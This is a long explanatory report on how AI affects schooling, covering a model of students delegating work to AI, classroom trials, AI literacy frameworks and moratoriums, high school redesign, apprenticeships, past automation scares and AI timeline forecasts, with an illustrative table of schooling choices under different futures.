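The Stanford economist Benjamin Davies (2026) models this temptation in *Course design in the age of AI* and asks how a teacher should respond. He writes a student's output on a task as effort^a × skill^(1−a), where *a* is high for tasks that reward effort and low for those that reward skill. Differentiating a page of functions by a given rule has an *a* close to 1, while choosing a method for an unfamiliar problem has a low *a*.

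In Davies's model, an effort of *e* tires the student by e²/2, so each extra bit of work is more tiring than the last. Skill grows in proportion to effort. A student can instead hand the task to AI, which takes no effort and produces a fixed amount of output, but the student then learns nothing. Davies assumes that students care only about today's output and effort, while the teacher cares only about the skill students gain.

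A hypothetical beginner has a skill of 1 and values each unit of output at 1. On a pure drill, where *a* is 1, the beginner does best with an effort of 1, which produces 1 unit of output. Subtracting 0.5 for the burden of that effort leaves a net gain of 0.5. On a mixed task, where *a* is one half, the best effort is 0.63, which produces 0.79 units. Subtracting 0.20 for effort leaves a net gain of about 0.6. Without AI, the teacher would set the drill, because the beginner works harder on it and so learns more.

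Now suppose AI's work on either task is worth 0.55. The beginner gives the drill to AI, so the teacher has to set the mixed task, and the beginner learns 37 percent less. If the value of AI's work rises to 0.7, the beginner will give it the mixed task as well. The teacher then has to set a task in which effort matters even less. If that task has an *a* of one quarter, for example, the beginner's effort falls to 0.45.

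More skilled students have less reason to hand the task to AI. With a skill of 4, the best effort on the mixed task is 1 and the net gain is 1.5, far more than AI offers. Such a student does the work, gains skill, and finds the next task more rewarding. Davies also considers AI that can both do whole tasks and make a student's own effort more productive. In that version, better AI makes skilled students learn faster and unskilled students learn more slowly, so the gap between them grows.

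The model's assumptions about students are deliberately bleak, since many students want to learn. The model also assumes that AI does equally well on every kind of task. That was doubtful when chatbots were good at drills and poor at open problems, but is more reasonable in late 2026. The assumption that matters most for schools is that the teacher can choose tasks but cannot stop students from handing them to AI. If a teacher can watch students work without AI, the beginner goes back to the drill and learns as much as before.

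### What to learn before handing it over

Contractor and Reyes summarize two studies of people at work that bear on whether people need existing skill to learn from using AI. In one, an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones, perhaps because the senior lawyers could see why the AI's draft was better or worse than their own. In the other, programmers had to learn a code library that was new to them, and those who had AI help did much worse when tested afterward without it. Their general programming experience did not protect them when the particular skill was new. Developers who asked the AI to explain its code did better than those who let it do the work.

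Checking AI's answers raises a similar difficulty. A student who asks AI to explain photosynthesis has to judge whether the explanation is right and matches the course, which is hardest for those who know least. *Verified, not generated* (2026) calls this the "judgement burden" and predicts that AI study materials will help stronger students most if students have to check the materials themselves. If a tutor checks them first, weaker students should benefit too. The Kenyan entrepreneurs who followed an AI adviser's unsuitable suggestions also had trouble judging what it told them.

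Beginners can still safely use AI to get explanations, extra problems and comments on their attempts. The Middlebury students knew almost nothing about their topics and learned more with AI than without it, and the people in the GRE trial improved with AI tutors from the first hour. The danger is in letting AI do the exercises that are meant to teach them. Requiring students to try a problem before getting help is a reasonable rule, since most of the instructors in the 19-university trial did so, though nobody has isolated its effect.

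How much of a skill people need before they can check a machine's work is much less certain. A rough idea of the answer is enough to check a calculator. Checking an essay's argument means noticing when the evidence does not support the claim, and people may learn that mainly by writing their own arguments. If so, students still need to write essays, though perhaps fewer of them. The trials cannot settle this, because they lasted from an hour to a few terms and mostly tested what students could do alone. None followed students for years to see whether those who skipped unaided practice could catch a machine's mistakes. The calculator trials cannot settle it either, because nearly all the children in them were also learning arithmetic by hand.

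Until somebody runs such a trial, the safer order is for students to practice a skill unaided, then use AI while checking its output, and only then delegate the task to it. Too much unaided practice wastes some hours, but delegating too early may produce graduates who cannot tell when the AI is wrong, and they might not find that out until they are at work.

Practicing unaided takes supervised time, which is scarce. Schools could free up some of it by having students get more of their explanations from an AI tutor at home and do more of their exercises in class. The trials support each change separately, but none tested the two together.

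## What schools are being asked to do in 2026

Schools have had to respond to AI without waiting for long trials. Most US states have responded piecemeal, according to *Leading Through Uncertainty* (2026), a report based on a survey and interviews of state education officials by CRPE, a research center at Arizona State University. Some reformers want to teach every child about AI, while others want to keep AI out of class to protect reading, knowledge and unaided practice. Others want to rebuild high school around projects and relationships, expand apprenticeships, or prepare children for a life in which paid work matters less. Most of these arguments are going on at once in California.

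### AI literacy for everyone

The most developed proposal is to teach AI literacy, meaning how AI systems work, how to use and check them, and when not to use them. On June 18, 2026, the OECD and the European Commission published a framework for teaching it in primary and secondary schools. More than 2,000 people from over 100 countries had commented on a draft (Rowe, 2026, *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*).

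The framework describes 19 competences in four groups: engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and shaping it. In *Your AILit Framework is Here!*, an article written with the help of AI agents, Rostan gives examples of students learning to evaluate what an AI system produces, split a problem into parts and decide which to give to AI, and compare the environmental impacts of different systems.

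The case for the framework is that children use AI whether or not anyone teaches them about it. The European Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners* reports that 68 percent of teenagers use AI and that schools have no shared idea of what to teach them. Rowe adds that students should learn to decide "not only how to use AI, but when not to use it".

Teachers who commented on the draft framework wanted material for the lessons they already give, so the final version has activities for different subjects, some of which need no computer. It does not add a subject to the timetable. In science, for example, a teacher might have children work out a rule for sorting animal pictures into "bird" and "not bird" from a dozen examples, then ask them to sort a penguin and a bat. The children would see how a system that learns from examples can go wrong on a case unlike the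 ones it learned from.

No country has to adopt the framework, but some governments had already gone further. In 2025 China's education ministry issued guidelines for teaching about AI from primary school onward, and Beijing began requiring at least eight hours of AI lessons a year. The ministry also told primary schools not to let children use chatbots on their own to generate open-ended content. The United Arab Emirates made AI a subject in state schools from kindergarten to the end of high school. Estonia's AI Leap program, which began in September 2025, aimed to give about 20,000 students in the tenth and eleventh grades access to AI systems and to train their teachers.

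In the United States, President Donald Trump signed an executive order in April 2025 that created a White House task force on AI education and a national AI competition for students, and told agencies to favor AI in grants for teacher training. US law bars the federal government from setting the curriculum, so the states decide what to teach. California's 50-member working group produced guidance in December 2025 and a model policy in June 2026, according to the California Department of Education's *Artificial Intelligence Working Group* (2026). Schools don't have to follow the guidance, as the department notes in *Learning With AI, Learning About AI*.

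AI literacy closely resembles the computer literacy courses of the 1980s and the later campaign for coding. It shares an organizer with the coding campaign, since CodeAI, the nonprofit that coordinated the drafting, is Code.org under a new name. Its content could date as quickly. In an article promoting the draft framework, the World Economic Forum (2025) listed "prompt engineering", or wording requests so that a model answers them well, among the skills students need. Early users learned tricks such as telling a chatbot to think step by step, which newer models do without being told. A course in these tricks would have gone out of date as quickly as one in WordPerfect's function keys.

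Supporters can reply that the final framework is mostly about judgment and that using AI tools does not count as AI literacy. That is a good answer about skills, but the facts about AI that students have to learn are more likely to become outdated. According to Rostan, these include that AI lacks critical thinking and ethical reasoning. A teenager who has read that AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis may reasonably ask what "critical thinking" means here. Lessons on how models learn from data, and why they can be confidently wrong, should stay accurate longer than a list of things they cannot do.

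Teacher training may be a bigger obstacle than content. Singh (2026), in *We finally have a definition · it's still half the problem*, praises the framework's structure but notes that it provides no money to train teachers. Rostan cites an OECD survey in which about one in three teachers used AI in 2024, and most of the others said they didn't know enough to teach with it.

Nobody has measured what students learn from the framework, which is less than six months old. The next PISA round, in 2029, will test media and AI literacy for the first time, according to KI-Campus' *AI Literacy Framework published by OECD and the European Commission* (2026). The results will show which countries' students do well but, like the 2025 results, they won't show whether lessons are the reason. In the 2025 round, students who had lessons in judging AI output had no advantage over those who didn't, after adjusting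 for family background.

### Limits on AI in class

Some large districts have decided to keep AI away from students for now. New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, imposed a moratorium on AI in city schools in September 2026, citing privacy, and Los Angeles took similar measures. In CalMatters' *Why California teachers want a statewide pause on AI in classrooms* (2026), Jeff Freitas, the president of the California Federation of Teachers, asks the governor for a statewide moratorium. It would last until a new law gave teachers training and a say in how schools use AI, protected privacy, and stopped AI from replacing teachers.

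A union has an interest in protecting teachers' jobs, and privacy is as much a reason to write better contracts with AI companies as to stop using their products. The parent union, the American Federation of Teachers, has signed a privacy agreement with Microsoft. It also runs an academy that trains teachers to use AI, with money from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, although its slogan for classrooms is "Devices Down, Eyes Up, and Hands On".

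The stronger case for limits is about learning. *A New Direction for Students in an AI World*, a Brookings report of January 2026, concluded that for now "the risks of utilizing AI in education overshadow its benefits" (quoted in fitzyhistory, 2026, *What Brookings Gets Right About AI in Schools*). The education researcher William Penuel, who reviewed the report for the National Education Policy Center at the University of Colorado, praises its breadth but objects that it does not weigh its evidence systematically or make clear who should carry out its 12 recommendations (Penuel, 2026, *NEPC Review*).

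The classroom trials are a better guide, and they support something narrower than a moratorium. They found harm when students could get answers from a chatbot while practicing a new skill, and gains when instructors built tools for their own classes. A moratorium stops both, but students can still open a chatbot on a phone while doing homework. Winthrop, in *3 reasons why ‘going slow to go fast’ is the right approach*, asks schools to adopt AI slowly, guided by evidence, which would leave room for the tools that work. Winthrop also co-wrote the January report.

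Individual students can do something similar. In *How AI is changing what UAE students must learn*, Gajitos reports that Osama Dorgham, who heads the computing school at Curtin University Dubai, gave students this advice: "force yourself to work without AI and compare the result". The order matters because a student who reads the AI version first has already seen a way to solve the problem.

The closest precedent is the calculator, which most American schools withheld until children had learned arithmetic by hand. Those schools could still assign the practice as homework, but that may no longer work.

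Opponents of limits say that schools are hiding from the world their students will live in. *Optimizing AI’s Role in K-12 Education* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, argues that schools cannot prepare students for a world full of AI by "shutting it out of the classroom", though Sexton also wants to protect human relationships and hands-on skills. *Students Don’t Have Cell Phones. Or Screens. Or Jobs* (Bauschard, 2026) makes the argument most sharply. Bauschard asks why schools work so hard to make students pay attention to a curriculum that may no longer prepare them for adult life, and guesses that schools put 1 to 5 percent as much energy into preparing students for AI as into taking away their phones, though Bauschard says this is an impression and not a measurement.

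Bauschard's main evidence is two 2026 studies of phone bans. One, in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, found that locking phones in pouches cut phone use but had an average effect on test scores close to zero. The other, from Harvard, covered about 3.3 million students in 4,600 schools and found that strict limits raised yearly progress in reading and mathematics by about 0.01 standard deviations, equal to one or two weeks of learning. If that gain repeated every year for 12 years, it would reach 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 55th percentile. Nobody has followed students long enough to know whether the gains accumulate.

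These results are weak evidence about AI limits, because a phone ban only removes a distraction and a student without a phone can still daydream, whereas a limit on AI makes the student do the exercise. As for preparation, most 15-year-olds had already used a chatbot by 2025 without much help from school, but few can arrange for someone to watch them write an essay for an hour. Bauschard's question about whether the essay is still the right thing to teach is harder to answer, and the trials cannot settle it because they kept the existing curriculum.

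The moratoriums are too new to evaluate. New York and Los Angeles students will take state tests in spring 2027, and researchers could compare their progress with that of students in cities that kept AI. The comparison would measure only the effect of AI in class, since students everywhere can use it at home.

### Rebuilding high school

Other reformers think high school itself is out of date. Brookings' *Redesigning California's education systems for an AI world* (2026) calls redesign of secondary schools "essential to setting students up for success in an AI world". LAist's *California must redefine college, career readiness in age of AI, report says* (2026) describes a demand that the state change what students must do to count as ready for college or a career.

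The idea has support well beyond California. The Learning Policy Institute, an education research organization, says that high schools still follow a "factory model" from a century ago. It lists leaders in red and blue states, from Indiana and Kentucky to New York and Washington, who are writing "graduate profiles" of what a student should be able to do and changing graduation requirements to match. The XQ Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new kinds of high school, says the world "requires an entirely new kind of education". *‘Stage Is Shifting Rapidly’ for High Schools* (O'Donnell, 2026) reports that XQ also found states were doing an uneven job of getting schools to teach critical thinking and offer internships and college courses.

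At Latitude High School in Oakland, students have worked together to design a self-driving vehicle to help elderly people. The Anaheim Union High School District, which has 26,000 students in 20 schools, has tried redesign on a larger scale. More than 80 percent of its students are high-needs. The district partnered with colleges, health agencies and local businesses, and invested in community schools, which offer families services such as health care alongside lessons. LA School Report presents this work as a roadmap for other districts.

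Research on adolescence gives some support to the part of the plan about relationships. *High School as a Launch Point*, part of a large research project on California's schools called Getting Down to Facts, describes the teenage years as a time when the brain changes easily and young people are especially sensitive to others and become better at abstract thinking. It argues that schools with strong relationships can make use of this. That is a good reason for teachers to know their students well, but it was equally good in 1990, and AI has brought the reformers more attention than new evidence.

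Projects have an advantage they did not have in 1990, because beginners are less tempted to have AI do open-ended work than drills, as in Davies's model. A group that has to build a vehicle and show it to the people who will ride in it would gain little from a chatbot's essay. But beginners in the model also learn less from open-ended work, so a school that replaced most drills with projects might teach its weaker students less.

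A July essay in Fortune (2026) compared the coming change to the spread of the high school, when the United States opened an average of one a day for 30 years. It pointed to Alabama, which has asked for a waiver from parts of federal education law with a proposal centered on reimagining high school. The comparison is misleading because a town that opened a high school in 1885 gave its teenagers several more years of general schooling. Alabama's teenagers are already in high school, and the question is how they should spend their time there. The movement for 21st-century skills is a much closer precedent, and its projects often crowded out academic content.

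The main objection to redesign is that students would lose knowledge in exchange for an adaptability that schools may not be able to teach by itself, because thinking skills transfer poorly. There is some evidence from California that academic requirements help the students reformers worry about most. Many districts there require everyone to take the "A–G" courses, the sequence that the state's public universities require for admission. The Public Policy Institute of California reported an apparent benefit for low-income students in *Rigorous High School Graduation Requirements Appear to Help Low-Income Students* (2025), though critics had feared that such rules would stop disadvantaged students from graduating.

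Kevin Fleming, an education consultant, argues the opposite. He worries that a single university-prep sequence limits students who want a community college, a trade or the military, according to Lassen News' *Report considers how high school graduation requirements shape children’s futures*. The Committee of Ten and the Smith-Hughes Act reflected the same disagreement. The reformers' best reply is that a project can teach the academic subject if the teacher designs it to. For example, students could derive their vehicle's braking distance before checking it with software. Teachers need time and training to do this well, and the new math failed partly because many teachers had little of either.

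PACE's *Building on What Works*, a policy brief on Los Angeles, comes closest to an evaluation. It found better educational outcomes among students who completed career pathways, which link academic courses with technical ones. Students who complete a pathway have stayed in school and stuck with a program, so they would probably have done better than average anyway. The randomized trial of Career Academies is stronger evidence for adding a small program of this kind, but not for rebuilding whole high schools.

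### Apprenticeships and learning on the job

People who want more learning at work start by pointing to the shortage of first jobs. In *High Schools Need a New Model for a New Economy*, Laband writes that employers are offering teenagers summer jobs at record-low rates and that career-connected learning "will prepare students for jobs that keep shifting". The Fortune essay adds that only 61 percent of students who enroll in college earn a degree within six years. A route that paid them while they learned might have been better for the other 39 percent.

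Governments have done more on this proposal than on any other. Another executive order of April 2025 set a goal of more than a million new active apprentices in the United States. Since July 2026, low-income students have been able to use federal grants for job courses as short as eight weeks. California created its Golden State Pathways Program in 2022 and a master plan for career education in 2025. Getting Down to Facts' *High School Coursetaking in California* mentions both. The California Department of Education treats internships and youth apprenticeships as part of high school redesign, so the two proposals share a budget and many supporters.

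Universities face similar pressure. In *As AI upends entry-level job market, California higher ed must adapt now*, Justus and Janos (2026) warn colleagues who dislike thinking of a degree as job training that many departments will be at risk unless they emphasize technology and career placement. A 2025 federal law adds to the danger. Under it, an undergraduate program can lose access to federal student loans if its graduates typically earn less four years after graduating than people with only a high school diploma. Because the test looks at people who graduated four years earlier, a university could close a program based on the job market of several years before.

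Anyone who promotes the trades has to address the precedent of Smith-Hughes and the evidence that trade skills lose value as workers age. Bauschard adds that AI is increasingly combining with robotics to automate physical work too. Manual jobs in unpredictable places have held up well so far, but that may not last through the career of a 16-year-old who starts an apprenticeship in 2026 and will be 40 in 2050.

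The trades also have a limited number of openings, so learning one can be excellent advice for a single student but poor advice for a whole generation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 80,000 openings a year for electricians, while nearly 4 million Americans finish high school each year. If one graduate in 20 trained as an electrician, almost 200,000 newcomers would compete for those jobs, and pay would probably fall, as it did for taxi drivers after GPS arrived.

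Supporters can answer that apprenticeships could extend beyond the building trades to fields such as accounting, insurance and nursing, with general schooling continuing alongside, as in Norway. This would directly address the loss of junior office jobs. But this part of the proposal is untested, because nobody knows how large a subsidy a bank would want for taking on a teenager whose work an AI system could do in seconds.

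### A life with less paid work

The boldest proposal is to prepare children for an economy that needs much less of their labor. Its supporters ask schools to give more weight to the purposes that would remain if jobs became scarce, though they rarely ask schools to stop preparing students for jobs. The January Brookings report says schools should "help young people learn to live together", according to Mutantfrog's *AI undermines education and even the Brookings Institution can see it clearly*. Getting Down to Facts' *Adolescence and the Reimagined High School* similarly recommends more time for reasoning about public questions and reflecting on what matters, in the hope of building "civic purpose and individual and community wellbeing".

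Amir Zeid, dean of a Gulf college that has just launched a degree in applied AI for healthcare, had simpler advice for students at the Dubai event: "Just learn board games, go back to reading, avoid screens, and talk to people."

The strongest argument for this proposal is that most of what it recommends is worth doing anyway. Someone who enjoys history, can play an instrument and knows how to run a meeting is better off for it, whether or not they have a job. In 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, California voters approved about a billion dollars a year for arts and music in schools, for reasons unrelated to automation.

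Some evidence also suggests that people don't automatically use free time well. In 1929 and 1930 the textile mill that employed most of the Austrian village of Marienthal shut down. The social scientists Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied the village soon afterwards and found that people did less even though they had far more time. Loans from the workers' library fell by about half between 1929 and 1931, although the library had stopped charging for them. But the villagers were poor and had little hope of work, so the study may be better evidence about unemployment than about comfortable leisure. It also cannot show whether different schooling would have helped.

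The leisure that forecasters predicted in the 1960s never came. If schools stopped preparing students for work because of similar forecasts, and those also proved wrong, poorer students would be hurt more than richer ones. A cleaner's child who had spent high school on philosophy and tennis would have lost the main chance to learn something employers pay for, without the tutors, family contacts and money that a banker's child could fall back on.

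Supporters can reply that 2026 is different because AI can now do intellectual work as well as physical and clerical work. Even if they are right, schools could prepare for both possibilities by improving the history and music they already teach, without cutting mathematics. No one can have directly evaluated this proposal yet, because no school system has ever sent its graduates into an economy that did not need them to work.

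### Competing for the same hours

AI literacy takes the least time. Beijing's minimum of eight hours is under 1 percent of a school year of roughly 1,000 hours, and teachers can cover some of it within other subjects, such as by showing a history class what a chatbot got wrong about the Armada. Schools can also teach AI literacy while limiting AI use. China teaches primary school children about AI but restricts what they may do with it. The two goals conflict only if AI literacy requires students to spend a lot of time using AI. Estonia's program, for example, depends on students having the tools, so a moratorium like New York's would rule it out.

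Protecting unaided practice takes much more class time. If English, mathematics, science and history each set aside one hour a week for supervised writing or problem solving, that would come to 144 hours over a 36-week year, nearly as much as a full course. Some of this time would replace lectures that students could get from an AI tutor at home. The rest would come out of discussion, experiments or projects, so a school that also tried to rebuild itself around projects would soon run short of hours. Projects done in class without AI could serve both purposes if they gave students enough repetition to learn the basic skill.

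Existing requirements limit what schools can add to a student's timetable. A Californian who takes six courses a year has 24 places over four years. The A–G sequence takes 15 and the state's physical education requirement takes two, which leaves about seven. A career pathway of three or four courses fits. An internship for two days a week in the last two years would use the equivalent of about five of the seven, leaving two for everything else, including computing, a third year of a language and any extra music.

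A district could find more room by dropping A–G for some students, as Fleming's argument implies. Those students would lose the courses that seem to help low-income students most, and many would have to guess at 14 which route they will want at 18. Norway partly avoided this by letting apprentices qualify for college later.

The subjects that would matter most in a life with less paid work have the fewest defenders when schools have to drop something. Universities require mathematics and English, employers support career pathways, and technology companies fund AI lessons. When California's high schools added computer science, enrollment in humanities courses and electives fell.

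## How far past scares are a guide to advanced AI

How schools should divide those hours depends partly on how much paid work today's children will find. Many people feared that machines would cause lasting mass unemployment in the 1930s, in the 1960s, in the 1980s, when the worry was robots and microchips, and again in the 2010s, when Frey and Osborne's estimate that 47 percent of US jobs were at high risk of automation made headlines. Each time they were wrong. Judging by this record, people who fear AI are probably wrong too, but the record is a good guide only if AI resembles earlier machines.

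### Two centuries of new jobs

Fear of machines is much older than the American scares. In *The Past and Future of Work*, the economic historians Schneider and Vipond (2023) trace it back to Aristotle. They also retell the story that Elizabeth I objected to a knitting machine in 1589 because it would make beggars of her subjects. They report that over the past 200 years economies have created more jobs in total than they have lost.

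Economies replaced lost jobs in two ways. When a machine makes boots cheaper, people spend some of what they save on other things, and somebody has to make those. The machine also creates new work, such as repairing it or selling the extra boots. There can still be too few jobs for years if people and firms spend too little, as the 1966 commission found, but governments know how to treat that problem.

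Many displaced workers still did badly. When machines took over British bootmaking in the 19th century, about 150,000 jobs disappeared and about 142,000 new ones appeared, but the hand bootmakers did not move into them. A father who apprenticed his son to a bootmaker in 1860 could have been right that Britain would have plenty of work in 1890 and still have chosen the wrong trade. In the United States, automatic switching pushed telephone operators into worse-paid jobs or out of work.

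Hand spinners fared worst. Hand spinning occupied up to a tenth of the British population in 1770, most of them women, before machines wiped it out. Few of the spinners found other work, and the loss lasted at least into the 1830s. Sixty years is longer than most working lives, so it is misleading to call the loss temporary.

Old methods could also survive long enough for some workers to retire before their trade disappeared. Sailing ships carried cargo well into the age of steam, and water remained a major power source for American factories until the end of the 19th century.

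### Why AI may be different

A riveting machine could not keep the boot factory's accounts or sell its boots, so people did. Advanced AI might do both the old work and the new work it creates. Schneider and Vipond describe this as the central claim of those who expect permanent unemployment. If the boot machines had been able to do every job they created, Britain would have lost 150,000 jobs without gaining any.

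Economists argue that people could still have work even if AI were better than them at everything, as long as there is not enough AI to go round. Suppose an AI system checks 50 invoices an hour and a clerk checks 10. If other firms will pay $100 an hour for the system, nobody will use it on invoices for less than $2 each, so the clerk can earn up to $20 an hour. But if computing power becomes so plentiful that the system rents for $10 an hour, checking an invoice is worth 20 cents, and the clerk can earn only $2 an hour, which nobody could live on. The argument is correct, but people's pay is safe only while AI stays expensive.

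AI may also make more schooling a less reliable response to automation. When machines took over farm and factory work, people could stay in school longer and get office jobs, which is why high school and college paid off so well. But AI supplies much of the codified knowledge that schools teach, so more schooling may lead students towards the work that AI does best. Weak hiring of young office workers since 2022 may be an early sign of this, though its cause is disputed.

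AI is also improving quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest measurements of AI's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. On METR's tasks, which are mostly software, the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The best public models can now finish tasks that would take a skilled person several working days.

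In the same tests, AI was much weaker at judgment. METR had models design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. They have improved fastest at coding and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, so developers can train models on huge numbers of problems. Unfortunately, schools also like work with easily checked answers, because it is quick to mark.

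Schneider and Vipond think the 20th century may be the wrong source of precedents. Computers have mostly helped workers over the past 50 years rather than replacing them, whereas the inventors of 1750 to 1850 tried to replace human muscle and dexterity, much as AI developers are trying to replace human thinking. The First Industrial Revolution may therefore be the only precedent of comparable size. They add that an economist in 1750, even with excellent data and modern statistics, could not have predicted the next century.

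If they are right, the calm endings of the American scares are weaker evidence than they look. The Industrial Revolution is a precedent for a transition that can outlast the people caught in it, but not for permanent mass unemployment, since Britain eventually had far more jobs than before.

### What four scares can prove

Laplace's rule of succession gives one way to judge how much the record proves. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the rule puts the chance that it happens next time at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Lasting mass unemployment has followed none of the four past scares, so the rule puts the chance that it follows this one at (0 + 1)/(4 + 2), or about 17 percent.

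The extra 1 and 2 come from Laplace's assumption that, before any evidence, every possible chance from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. The rule then weights each possible chance by how well it fits what happened. If the true chance of disaster were 10 percent, four harmless scares in a row would happen about two-thirds of the time. If it were 80 percent, they would happen about once in 600 tries. The weighted average of all the possible chances is one-sixth. Adding two imaginary scares to the record, one harmless and one disastrous, gives the same result.

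So the 17 percent comes entirely from an imaginary disaster and a short list of real cases. It also changes a great deal depending on what goes on the list:

- Counting decades instead of scares, the past 200 years contain 20 decades without lasting mass unemployment. The rule then gives 1/22, or about 5 percent, for the next decade, and 22 percent for at least one of the next six.
- Adding the First Industrial Revolution as a fifth case, and treating what happened to the spinners as lasting mass unemployment, gives 2/7, or 29 percent.
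- Counting only machines that could do most intellectual work leaves no cases at all. The rule then gives 1/2, which is just its starting point.

Deciding what happened in each case also takes judgment. The 1930s count as a harmless scare only because weak spending caused the unemployment, which the war ended.

From 5,000 years of sunrises, Laplace calculated odds of about 1.8 million to one in favor of the sun rising tomorrow, but added that anyone who knew why it rises would be much surer. People disagree about the equivalent question for AI, which is whether there will always be something that only people can do, or that they can do more cheaply. Anyone with a firm view on that should give it far more weight than the count of past scares. For everyone else, four cases are enough to make lasting mass unemployment less likely than not, but nowhere near enough to dismiss it.

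### A child who starts school in 2026

A five-year-old who starts kindergarten in 2026 will finish high school in 2039 and turn 67 in 2088. The AI capabilities that matter for that child are those of the 2040s to 2080s, and a school can't respond quickly even if it predicts them correctly.

England's switch to teaching programming was fast for a curriculum reform, with the announcement in January 2012 and the first lessons in September 2014. Even so, the first children to follow the new curriculum from the age of five will not leave school until 2027, and AI can already write the programs they learned to write. California took longer to change its science teaching, adopting new standards in 2013 but not approving textbooks to match until 2018. If the state adopted another revision in 2027 and took as long, the books would reach this year's kindergartners in about sixth grade.

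The AI Futures Project, a group known for its "AI 2027" scenario, thinks there is no time for anything like that. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that AI will probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow it down. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, when this year's kindergartners will be in first grade.

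Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because AI is helping with the research. The forecasters' own model had given less than a 4 percent chance of an effect this large by now. But METR's range for the speedup is wide, from 1.3 to 3 times, and outsiders can't check the estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors.

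The AI Futures Project has also changed its forecasts often. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), published in December, put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. By April, one of the forecasters had moved the date from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing a single assumption in the group's model, about whether time horizons will grow ever faster, could move the date from 2028 to 2049. The forecasters deserve credit for updating in public, but a school board that rewrote its plans each time would have done so three times in a year.

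*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports much later dates from a panel of AI experts surveyed in April and May. The panel forecast when AI will be able to outdo 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their non-physical tasks. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree such AI exists before 2100. If that happens, the median expert put the chance of it happening by 2039 at 25 percent, by 2050 at 50 percent and by 2065 at 75 percent. Multiplying each figure by 80 percent gives a rough chance of 20 percent by the time this year's kindergartners leave high school, 40 percent by age 29 and 60 percent by age 44.

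The panel's definition allows the AI to cost up to five times as much as a person, so many employers might have no reason to switch even then. On the other hand, the survey was already out of date when it closed. Panelists expected METR's time horizon at 80 percent reliability to be 3 to 4 hours by the end of 2026, but a new model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, while they were still answering.

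Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored the forecasts of the previous 18 months and found that most underestimated how quickly AI's capabilities would improve. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published a solution to one, found by its AI, in September 2026. But Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

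Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks that benchmarks such as METR's exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He compared extrapolations from METR's tests with OpenAI's and Google's figures on how their own staff use AI. The extrapolated length of tasks that models finish 80 percent of the time was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Anthropic has not published comparable data. The gap may be smaller, because real work includes badly described and even impossible tasks, which a good test leaves out. Still, this kind of gap would help explain why AI has solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics while most office workers still have their jobs.

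Schools cannot rely on any of these forecasts to know what 2050 will be like. If METR's trend continued, AI could complete a single task equal to 40 years of full-time work by about the spring of 2030, and nobody knows whether the measure would still be meaningful by then. The sensible course is to plan for several futures and look for a kind of schooling that would work tolerably well in all of them.

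### Choosing without knowing

The table below uses invented numbers to illustrate how well three kinds of schooling might serve students in three possible futures. The scores cover a student's whole life, at work and outside it, and 100 represents a good general education in a world where AI remains a tool. "AI-specific courses" means giving up a substantial part of the timetable to learn current AI systems, far more than Beijing's eight hours a year.

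| | AI stays a tool | AI does most intellectual work | AI does nearly all work | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad general schooling | 100 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| AI-specific courses | 105 | 50 | 35 | 35 |
| Trade schooling | 80 | 75 | 30 | 30 |

If AI stays a tool, AI-specific courses do only slightly better than general schooling, because employers rarely pay extra for skills that most applicants have. Trade schooling does best if AI takes over office work and robots lag behind. If little human work is needed, general schooling does best because it leaves people with more to enjoy and a better chance of following public arguments. General schooling's worst-case score is 50, compared with 35 for AI-specific courses and 30 for trade schooling, so a cautious parent would choose it.

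Someone willing to put odds on the three futures can instead average the scores, weighted by those odds. With odds of 40, 40 and 20 percent, for example, general schooling scores 40 + 24 + 10 = 74. The first column below lists the odds in the order of the futures above.

| Odds (%) | General | AI-specific | Trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 / 15 / 5 | 92 | 93 | 77 |
| 40 / 40 / 20 | 74 | 69 | 68 |
| 20 / 65 / 15 | 67 | 59 | 69 |
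| 5 / 35 / 60 | 56 | 44 | 48 |

The odds in the second row roughly fit the expert panel's forecasts, which imply a 60 percent chance that AI could do at least most intellectual work by 2065. The last row is closer to what someone persuaded by the AI Futures Project might expect. General schooling comes out ahead in both rows, although the two groups' timelines differ by decades. Trade schooling comes out ahead only if the chance of the middle future is above 57 percent, which requires confidence that AI will be able to do office work and that robots will not be able to do plumbing for a very long time. AI-specific courses come out ahead only if AI is more than twice as likely to stay a tool as not, and never by more than five points.

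Different scores would give different answers. Someone who values schooling only for the pay it brings might score all three choices at 30 in the last future. All three would then have the same worst case, but general schooling would never fall more than 15 points behind the best choice, while each of the others could fall 25 behind. The score of 75 for trade schooling in the middle future assumes that few other people choose it. If a large part of a generation trained as electricians and the score fell to 60, trade schooling would never beat general schooling.

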